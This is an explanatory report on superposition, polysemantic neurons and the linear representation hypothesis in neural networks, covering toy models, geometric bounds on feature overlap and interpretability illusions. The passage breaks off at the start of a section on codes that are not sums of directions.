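# Superposition and the granularity of features in neural networks

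## What are neurons, directions and features?

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the network uses them. To do this, researchers need a unit of analysis, the smallest piece of the network that can sensibly be said to represent something. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single entry in one of the lists, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field has therefore turned to directions, which are patterns across many neurons. The usual explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Other researchers split a single neuron into the separate roles it plays in different contexts, and some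 work from 2026 defends using whole neurons as the unit.

The disagreement matters in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for its use in AI safety and lists applications including editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour and monitoring its internal state. Each requires first choosing what to edit, steer or monitor.

### One layer, written out

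Most of the argument concerns one kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. It takes in a vector x and passes it to m neurons. Neuron j has a list of incoming weights wⱼ, with one weight for each entry of x, and a bias bⱼ. Its activation is

aⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. σ is the nonlinearity, for instance ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron j also has a list of outgoing weights uⱼ. The layer's output is the sum of these lists, each scaled by its neuron's activation, plus an output bias c:

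y = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ + c

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (2, −1) and bias −1. The input (1.5, 0.5) gives an activation of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The input (0.5, 1) gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If the outgoing weights are (1, 3), the neuron adds (1.5, 4.5) to the output for the first input and nothing for the second. The incoming weights and bias determine which inputs the neuron responds to, and the outgoing weights determine how its response affects the output.

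Llama 3 and other recent language models use a gated variant of this layer called SwiGLU. Each neuron in it has two lists of incoming weights. It computes a weighted sum with each list, applies the nonlinearity to one of the sums, and multiplies the two results. The questions below are the same for these neurons.

### Activation space and its axes

The layer's m activations form a vector a, which is a point in an m-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space. A direction is a vector v in the same space, usually with non-zero entries for many neurons. If v has length one, the dot product v · a measures how far a extends along v.

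The network itself also makes this measurement. A neuron in a later layer first computes the dot product of its incoming weights and its inputs, which measures the earlier layer's activity along the direction given by those weights. Measuring along a slanted direction takes no more computation than measuring along a single axis.

Suppose two neurons represent two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles. If the features have the values 3 and 1, the neurons' activations are about 2.8 and 1.4. Neither activation equals the value of either feature, but the dot product of the activations with the first direction is 3, and with the second it is 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this 45-degree rotation to illustrate that both neurons can respond to both features while the directions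 stay orthogonal and no information is lost.

In some spaces, there is no reason to look at the neurons rather than any other set of axes, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes one set from another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model first encodes words. If we apply any invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that read them, the coordinates change but the model computes exactly what it did before.

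The hidden layer of an MLP is different, because σ acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts on. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they mostly reserve the word "neuron" for these axes. A privileged basis may encourage features to line up with the neurons, but it does not force them to.

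The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains both kinds of space. For every token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers both read from this stream through weight matrices and add their results back through other matrices. The embedding argument therefore applies to the stream too, so nothing in the architecture gives its individual coordinates a meaning.

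The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, but training can leave traces of one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took on extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread thinly across all the coordinates. They then swapped in a normalisation step that treats all axes alike and rotated the trained model at random. Its loss barely changed, so the model did not depend on those coordinates. Another model, trained with a random rotation between the stream and the layers, learned just as well and had no such outliers in its stream. They tentatively suspected that the cause was Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately. A follow-up post,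 *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent yields the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one.

### A neuron for cats and cars

It makes sense to ask what a neuron represents, at least in the hidden layer of an MLP. For some neurons, the answer is clear. Many early interpretability studies used an image classifier called InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in this model that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. They checked these curve detectors in seven ways. In one, they set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, following their account of how the curve detectors work, and the replacements behaved much like the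 originals.

The same network contains neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues tested whether these share some visual quality by using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it strongly excites the neuron. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They call such a neuron polysemantic.

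A neuron that responds to several things is not necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, but these share the property of being dog heads. Nobody has proposed a shared property for the things that activate 4e:55, though it is people who judge them unrelated, and the network might group them by a quality for which people have no word. The definition from Barez and colleagues also requires that changing the neuron's activation influence the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts, so a neuron that responds to car fronts with no downstream effect would not qualify.

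Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network from its weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine individually.

Polysemantic neurons also seem to be common in language models, though they are hard to count reliably. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects some earlier figures. In one small language model, the neurons that researchers examined responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns each. In GPT-2, which has some 307,000 neurons, GPT-4 could write short explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, fewer than 2 per cent. The second figure depends partly on how good GPT-4 was at explaining, and a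 single short sentence is poorly suited to a neuron that responds to three different subjects. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activations into clusters by meaning before describing them, then revises each description against the neuron's actual activity. The resulting descriptions track that activity considerably better than descriptions written in one pass, so a neuron can be polysemantic and still be describable.

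Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to. Superposition is one explanation of it, and the rotated pair of features above shows that others are possible.

### Are all features directions?

This report has so far used the word "feature" without defining it, and the literature does not agree on a definition. Olah and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input. Barez and colleagues require it to be a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whatever form the representation takes.

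The linear representation hypothesis fills in the form. It holds that each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ in activation space, and that the activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by the current value fᵢ of its feature:

a(x) ≈ f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … , with one term for each of d features

The features may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, but the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate this claim from another often made alongside it, that a linear readout such as a dot product can recover the feature values from the activations. The second claim follows from the first when the feature directions are orthogonal, but may not when they overlap.

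*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim that features are directions. In the weak form, some or many of the features that a network uses are directions. In the strong form, all or nearly all of them are.

Good evidence supports the weak form. An early example was arithmetic on word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Since then, researchers have found single directions in language models that they can add or remove to change behaviour predictably. One of these makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this result does not show that the model represents refusal with that direction alone.

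The main argument for the strong form is efficiency. Networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a later layer can read a direction in a single step, so Elhage and colleagues expected in 2022 that other formats would generally be inefficient. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubted that the many confirmed directions are much evidence about the rest of what networks learn. A chess program has to respect the way a knight moves, but a collection of circuits could follow that rule without any direction representing it. Some known representations also need more than one direction, such as the circle on which some language models arrange the days of the week.

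Defenders can broaden the definition of "feature" to include circles, and one reader of the essay objected that researchers cannot use existing methods to distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people fail to understand. Smith replied that any structure that has a clear role in the computation but can't be described well in terms of directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and later wrote that the essay's title should have said "is wrong". The strong hypothesis seems false as a claim about every feature, but it is much less clear whether it fails only in a few unusual cases or for a large share of what networks do.

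### What "smaller than a neuron" can mean

People sometimes say that features are smaller than neurons. For directions, this means that there can be more of them. A layer with m neurons has exactly m axes, but it can hold more than m distinct directions, and each neuron can take part in many of them. "Smaller" is a slightly odd word for this, because a direction usually spans many neurons, and a neuron's axis is just the special case of a direction with a single non-zero entry.

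A context-dependent role is smaller in a more literal sense, since it belongs to a part of one neuron's connections. The weighted sum inside a neuron can be split into groups of inputs:

wⱼ · x + bⱼ = (sum over inputs in group A) + (sum over inputs in group B) + … + bⱼ

In a unit like 4e:55, group A might carry whiskers and cat eyes, and group B headlights and radiator grilles. On a picture of a cat, nearly all of the neuron's activation comes from group A. *PURE* (Dreyer et al., 2024) applies this idea by finding the upstream circuits that drive a polysemantic neuron on different inputs and treating the neuron as several purer units, one for each circuit. But this divides only the neuron's incoming side. Whichever group drives it, the neuron sends a single number through the same outgoing weights, so later layers need the rest of the activation vector to distinguish a cat from a car.

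### Four accounts of the units

Four answers to the question of units are in play.

- Neurons are the units, and a neuron that looks polysemantic has either an unusual feature or an incomplete description.
- The units are orthogonal directions that do not coincide with the neuron axes, so that there are at most m of them and a suitable rotation would give each feature an axis of its own.
- The units are overlapping directions, usually more of them than there are neurons, and the network tolerates some error when it reads them back. This is superposition.
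- The units are context-dependent roles, each tied to the subset of a neuron's inputs that drives it.

These accounts can be combined. InceptionV1 has curve detectors that fit the first account well, but unit 4e:55, in a later layer, seems to need a different one. The last two accounts can describe the same neuron. If the directions for cats and for cars both have a large entry for that neuron, separate groups of its inputs may well produce its responses to cats and to cars. Some researchers will then report overlapping directions, while others will report that the neuron has two roles.

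## How can a layer represent more features than it has neurons?

A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than m features as directions, some of these directions must overlap, so measuring along one also picks up a little of the others. Superposition is useful when this interference is small or rare enough to tolerate, which depends on how often the features are active together and on how the network reads them.

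### Overlap and recoverability

The theory takes the additive picture of activations from the previous section and treats it as exact. Write f for the list of all d feature values, and let W be a matrix with m rows and d columns, whose columns are the feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The activation vector, again a sum of scaled directions, is

h = Wf

A decoder is any rule that takes h and returns an estimate of the feature values. The usual score for a decoder is R², which has a separate value for each feature:

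R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the feature)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions, and Shi and colleagues adopt the same definition in their survey. A set of features is in superposition if it meets both:

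- Overlap: the direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero dot product with the direction of at least one other.
- Recoverability: a single decoder estimates every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

The overlap condition rules out the rotated pair of orthogonal features from the previous section, and the recoverability condition rules out directions so close together that their values can't be recovered.

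Neither condition depends on the number of neurons, so two overlapping features in a layer of a thousand neurons can count as superposition. Elhage and colleagues had used the term only where features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues address this by counting the recoverable features per dimension. The interesting case is a count above one, which no set of orthogonal directions can reach.

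### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which has one dimension and two features. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features have opposite directions, +1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂, and their reconstructions are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

If only feature 1 is active, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only feature 2 is active, h is −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1, which is also correct. If both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and the decoder returns 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and produces a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total error is 2p².

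The alternative is to store only feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2, which gives an expected loss of p. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, the expected loss is 0.005 from sharing the dimension and 0.05 from dropping a feature. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever p is below one half. This comparison slightly favours sharing, because always outputting the dropped feature's average would be better than outputting 0. Using the average reduces the loss from dropping the feature to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below one third.

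A linear decoder does much worse with the same h. Its best estimate of feature 1 is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, this gives 0.55 when only feature 1 is active and −0.45 when only feature 2 is active, an error of 0.45 in both cases. As the features become sparser, these large errors become rarer only at the same rate, so R² stays at 1/2. The ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, because only a nonlinear decoder meets the tolerance.

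This matters for interpretability because researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear decoder trained on a network's activations. Here such a probe would score badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly, so a poor score doesn't show that the feature is missing.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three unit-length directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, have pairwise dot products of −1/2. Suppose the features are never negative, and we read each one by taking the dot product of h with its direction and applying ReLU.

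If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU removes the negative ones and leaves (t, 0, 0), so recovery is exact for every t. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the decoder picks out the right features but returns half their values. If all three are active with the same value, the three directions cancel and h is 0, as it is for an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

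*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colours. The three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If each colour can use at most two of the three primaries, no two colours share a point, but the palette no longer contains salmon or white.

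Restricting mixtures to two primaries also resolves the case that the ReLU decoder got half wrong. Only one such mixture fits that point, so a decoder that searches for it finds the correct values.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

These arrangements are as good as they could be. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared dot products obey

sum of (vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ d(d − m)/m

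The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon meet this bound. Each direction is 72 degrees from two of the others, with dot products of 0.31, and 144 degrees from the other two, with dot products of −0.81. The squares of these four dot products add up to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is 7.5.

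The bound follows from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least d²/m, reached when m eigenvalues each equal d/m. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum, so subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the off-diagonal entries. Arrangements that reach the bound, called tight frames, cover every dimension of the space equally.

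If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum on the left of the bound is the total squared error of a linear decoder that reads each feature along its own direction. For the pentagon, this error is 7.5. Other reading directions can reduce it to d − m, or 3 for the pentagon, and no linear decoder can do better. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the other three also gives an error of 3, so overlap has no advantage in a linear system when the features are independent.

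In a large layer, the overlap between any two features can be very small. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the best possible arrangement has a typical dot product of about 0.03. But the overlaps add up, and if all the features were active at once, the interference with each one would typically be about three times as large as its own signal. If only 20 were active, it would be about 0.13 times as large. Sparsity doesn't change the directions, but it means that few of the overlaps matter on any given input.

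The nonlinearity also helps. When exactly one of the pentagon's five features is active, with value 1, a linear readout along the feature directions has a squared error of 1.5. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the only remaining errors are two readings of 0.31, and the squared error falls to 0.19. Storing only two features would give an average squared error of 0.6, because the active feature would be one of those dropped three times out of five.

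A negative bias can remove the two remaining false readings. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU brings them to 0, but it also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Lengthening all the directions by about 20 per cent and subtracting correspondingly more restores the true reading to 1 and keeps the false ones at 0. This correction is right only for a feature with value 1, and a feature with value 0.5 now reads as 0.28. The best bias therefore depends on the values the features usually take and on how crowded the space is.

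### What training finds

Good arrangements exist, but that doesn't mean training will find them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with toy models trained on artificial features. Each feature was 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into h = Wx and rebuilt them as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature also had an importance Iᵢ, and training minimised the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by importance. A comparison model had no ReLU.

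With 20 features, 5 dimensions and steadily falling importance, the linear model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and left out the rest. The ReLU model did the same when the features were always active. As sparsity increased, it began to represent the less important features in opposite pairs, like the pair in the one-dimensional example. As sparsity rose further, the more important features joined them. At high sparsity, every feature overlapped with others, and positive interference and negative biases appeared. A smaller model with five features in two dimensions went from representing two orthogonal features to four in two opposite pairs at 80 per cent sparsity, and to all five in a pentagon at 90 per cent.

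The loss explains this pattern. For the linear model it has two parts, where |vᵢ| is the length of the direction:

sum of Iᵢ(1 − |vᵢ|²)² + sum of Iⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ)² over all i ≠ j

The left-hand sum falls as the model represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap more. For the ReLU model, when one feature is active with value 1, the overlap term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(vⱼ · vᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap then adds nothing to this term, and neither does a positive one that the bias can cancel. This case matters more as features become sparser, because inputs with two or more active features become rare.

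Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension to see how a model's treatment of a single feature changes. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. At each setting they trained ten models and discarded the one with the highest loss. The models either did not represent the second feature, represented it alone in the dimension, or represented it in the opposite direction to the first. The transitions between these outcomes were sharp because the calculated loss curves for the solutions cross, so the best solution changes abruptly from one to another. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

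That calculation covered only the solutions its authors had thought of. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published with the original article, in which Tom McGrath computes the exact loss for a version without a bias. He finds another regime at low sparsity, where both features get nearly the same positive weight of about 0.71 and the model can't tell them apart.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

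When all features were equally important and equally sparse, the directions fell into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature gets to itself. Shi and colleagues call this quantity feature capacity:

Cᵢ = |vᵢ|⁴ / (sum of (vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all j, including i itself)

A feature's capacity is 1 if it is orthogonal to all the others and falls as other directions overlap with it. For a corner of the pentagon, it is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 2/5. The capacities of all features can't add up to more than m, the number of neurons. In the trained models, they clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to one shape.

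| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A model with 30 dimensions contains many such shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its shape. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. They match because the overlap term in the loss acts as a kind of repulsion between directions.

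*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the features' capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, the features must separate into groups that occupy orthogonal subspaces, with each group forming a tight frame. This theorem accounts for all the shapes in the table. It assumes that the capacity is fully used, which is true in these toy models but which nobody has established for language models.

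Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly peculiar to their set-up. Unequal features distort it. When they made one of the pentagon's five features rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the model stopped representing it, and the other four formed two opposite pairs. Changing the loss can have a larger effect. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) whose quadratic loss favours one large group of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms many small shapes.

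The advantage of sharing is more robust than the shapes. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for a close relative of the toy model, with equally important features, no bias, and an odd power such as the cube in place of ReLU. The bounds describe how much the best weights reduce the error compared with always outputting 0. With orthogonal directions, or without a nonlinearity, the reduction is proportional to pm, where p is the probability that a feature is active and m is the number of dimensions. With overlapping directions and a cube, it can be proportional to pm³, provided there are more than m³ features and p is below roughly 1/m³. With ten dimensions, that means over a thousand features, each active on fewer than about one input in a thousand. Sharing then reduces the error by around a hundred times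 as much as keeping the features apart does, ignoring constant factors.

The upper and lower bounds agree only when the features are this sparse. For features that are active much of the time, sharing helps by at most a constant factor, at least if their values follow a well-behaved distribution.

### When features occur together

Most of these results assume that features are independent, but the features of real text are not. Elhage and colleagues tested some simple correlations. Features that always occurred together tended to get orthogonal directions. When there wasn't enough room, they ended up side by side or merged into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where their overlap does no harm.

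Prieto and colleagues used real text, dividing Wikipedia articles into 1.6 million training passages and recording which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. They then trained the same kind of ReLU model to compress and rebuild these lists of words. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, and in the trained model their directions pointed partly the same way. When "December" is present, it raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. This interference helps the reconstruction, so training does not push the model to filter it out.

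In the extreme case, the words vary together so closely that a passage contains at most m independent pieces of information. A linear decoder can then recover all d features exactly, even though d is larger than m and the directions overlap. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for recovery by a linear decoder. Real text only approximates this case, so the models used helpful overlap where they could and ReLU to suppress the remaining interference.

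Having very few dimensions and training with weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, both pushed the models towards helpful overlap. Filtering out noise requires a direction of length about one for every feature, so the squared weights add up to about d, the number of features. Projecting the features onto their main patterns of variation requires a total of only m, the number of dimensions.

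The resulting geometry differs from the pentagons. Words on related subjects form clusters, and the twelve months form a circle, as they do in some language models. The circle arises because neighbouring months appear together in the text more often than distant ones.

How to interpret an overlap depends on why the features share dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues contrast subjects such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which might share dimensions because they rarely come up together, with the days of the week, which might share them because their order matters. Separating the two subjects into independent features recovers what the network represents, but separating the days of the week discards their order.

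### How wide must a layer be?

The number of neurons a layer needs depends heavily on the decoder. Garg and colleagues ask how wide the layer must be for a linear decoder to recover every feature within a fixed error, for any combination of up to k active features. They assume that the feature directions and the decoder are both chosen optimally.

They prove that a width proportional to k² log d is enough. If no two directions have a dot product above ε/k, then k active features can add up to an error of at most ε. Finding d directions with dot products that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to (k/ε)² log d. They also prove that no linear decoder can do much better, since the width must grow at least as fast as k² log(d/k) / log k. So the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, but the number active at once can grow only with roughly the square root of the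 width.

Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides decoders that work with a narrower layer. One standard decoder finds the list of feature values that would produce the observed h and has the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this recovers the features exactly at a width proportional to k log(d/k). For a million features with 20 active at once, and with all constants set to 1, the two formulas give widths of about 5,500 for the linear decoder and 220 for the sparse one. The actual constants would change these widths, but doubling k roughly quadruples the width for the linear decoder and doubles it for the sparse one.

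In compressed sensing, the decoder has to know the directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee also requires the directions to satisfy a restricted isometry property. Roughly, every sparse combination of directions must keep almost the length it would have if they were orthogonal. Spreading the directions far apart isn't enough to ensure this. For example, the three at 120 degrees are as far apart as they can be, but they add up to zero.

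A network can't easily run this kind of search in one step. A neuron in the next layer takes a dot product, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity, so its limits are much closer to those of a linear decoder. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to each readout doesn't significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where ReLU made so much difference, because that example measured average error for one particular set of directions, while their result concerns how the required width grows when the decoder has to handle every combination. Larger activations wouldn't help either, since they magnify the interference as much as the signal.

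Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either on or off, and ask when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the active ones. If this must hold for every combination of active features, at most on the order of √m can be active at once, which matches the quadratic scaling for linear decoders. If the active features are random and occasional failures are acceptable, the limit rises to the order of m/log d, nearly as good as compressed sensing.

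One example of the random case has 50 features in 25 dimensions, all overlapping by the same amount. Six active features come out correctly in this example. The formula for the worst case guarantees success only for up to three active features, so some combination of four must fail.

A linear decoder can work even when the feature directions aren't nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues point out that the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. If "cat" and "happy" are stored in quite similar directions, a decoder could still separate them perfectly by reading each one along a direction orthogonal to the other's stored direction. The dot product between two stored directions therefore doesn't determine how much the features interfere when the network uses them.

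### From toy models to language models

These results show that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons and that training can produce such a representation, but not how much of this happens in a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The experimenters designed the artificial data to have more features than dimensions and made those features sparse. Both assumptions are plausible for language, but the experiment can't test them.

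The tasks also differ, since the toy models had to reconstruct every feature, while a language model has to predict the next token. A later layer might need only an approximate value for a feature, or might need the feature only in combination with others. Shi and colleagues note that a network can use a feature without recovering it to any particular accuracy. Some features that a reconstruction loss would preserve may also be useless for prediction.

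A more basic difficulty is that both parts of the definition require knowing the feature directions. These can be read from the columns of W in a toy model, but in a trained language model researchers have to guess which properties the network represents and then estimate their directions. If a layer with m neurons linearly represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, but it is hard to show that a layer represents that many.

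Liu and colleagues tested superposition indirectly in work from 2025 that Shi and colleagues discuss. They derived a prediction from a toy model with heavy superposition. When many directions share m dimensions more or less evenly, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so the part of the loss caused by interference should fall in proportion to 1/m as models get wider. In openly available language models, they found that the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. This is encouragingly close to the prediction, given how simple the toy model is. But they examined the overlaps only in the matrix that turns a model's final activations into predictions, treating each token as a feature, and the fit doesn't show that interference drives the loss in the rest of the network.

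## Does a neuron that responds to unrelated things prove superposition?

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, but inferring from this that its layer represents more features than it has neurons depends on five claims.

- The neuron responds to several properties across the network's inputs in general, and not just in the examples that somebody looked at.
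- The network represents those properties as separate features.
- Each feature has a direction, and the activations are a sum of these directions.
- The directions overlap.
- They overlap because the layer has too few neurons to keep them apart.

A polysemantic neuron does not by itself establish superposition in either the broad or the stronger sense. In the broad sense of the previous section, overlapping features count as superposition if a decoder can still recover them. People usually mean the stronger claim, that the network has fewer neurons than features.

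### Reading a neuron from its top examples

Researchers often work out what a neuron responds to by looking for a common theme in the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 coordinates for a sentence, and they listed the ten sentences with the highest values for each coordinate they examined. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what various songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and gave their dates, and those from novels described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

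Annotators then looked for patterns in the top sentences of 25 coordinates and 33 random directions, mixed with 29 random sets of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the coordinates, 82 per cent of the random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. Across four collections of text, a coordinate showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often near each other and share a theme. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the theme changes from one collection to the next. An arbitrary direction can therefore look meaningful within one collection and polysemantic across several, even if the network has assigned no features to it.

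These coordinates belong to the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't single out any axes, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. The hidden neurons of an MLP might do better. But Lawrence Chan's post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

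Some of BERT's coordinates did have a stable meaning. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a coordinate for about a quarter of all word-coordinate pairs. For about 1.6 per cent of pairs, it did so in the same direction in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce.

### Mixed neurons with orthogonal features

Suppose the top examples are reliable and a neuron really does respond to two separate features. Their directions may still not overlap. The 45-degree rotation from the first section shows why. Two neurons represent two features as

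a₁ = 0.71(f₁ + f₂)

a₂ = 0.71(f₁ − f₂)

If the features are independent and vary equally, both neurons are as mixed as possible. But the feature directions are orthogonal and the next layer can recover both values exactly, so the features are not in superposition. This can happen in a layer of any size. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, illustrates it for a layer with equal numbers of features and neurons. If we rotate a thousand features at random in a layer of a thousand neurons, practically every neuron will respond slightly to all thousand. We therefore learn little about how many features a layer holds by counting the things a neuron responds to.

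A rotation loses no information in the residual stream, but applying ReLU afterward can. If f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 3, a₂ is −1.4, which ReLU turns into 0. That leaves only a₁ = 2.8, and many other pairs of values would give the same result. A bias can prevent this. If both features stay between 0 and 1, adding 0.71 to the second neuron's input keeps it from going negative, and the next layer can subtract the 0.71. But then ReLU has no effect on these features. The rotation is therefore more plausible in a layer that passes features along than in one that uses its neurons to compute something from them.

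Chan gives several reasons why trained MLP neurons might still mix features. One is that training often settles on a good solution that isn't the best one. Sparse features make this more likely. If two independent features are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, so an error that occurs only then barely affects the loss. Chan considers this one of the most likely alternatives to superposition.

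A neuron may also represent a weighted combination of two features that tend to occur together. The features can look unrelated to people who haven't noticed the correlation, which might come from something obscure, such as the traces a camera leaves in its photographs.

In other cases the computation itself calls for a mixture. Chan trained a network with four ReLU neurons to multiply two independent numbers, x and y. It approximately used the identity

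xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and built each square out of ReLU pieces. A researcher who varied one input at a time would see a neuron respond to large x and also to large y, and might well call it polysemantic. But the problem has only two dimensions, and the network has four neurons. As Chan admits, one could also say that x + y and x − y are the natural features here, in which case the neurons were never polysemantic. Chan doubts that correlated features or useful mixtures explain the clearest cases in language models, where the things that excite a neuron almost certainly have nothing to do with each other.

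### Codes that are not sums of directions

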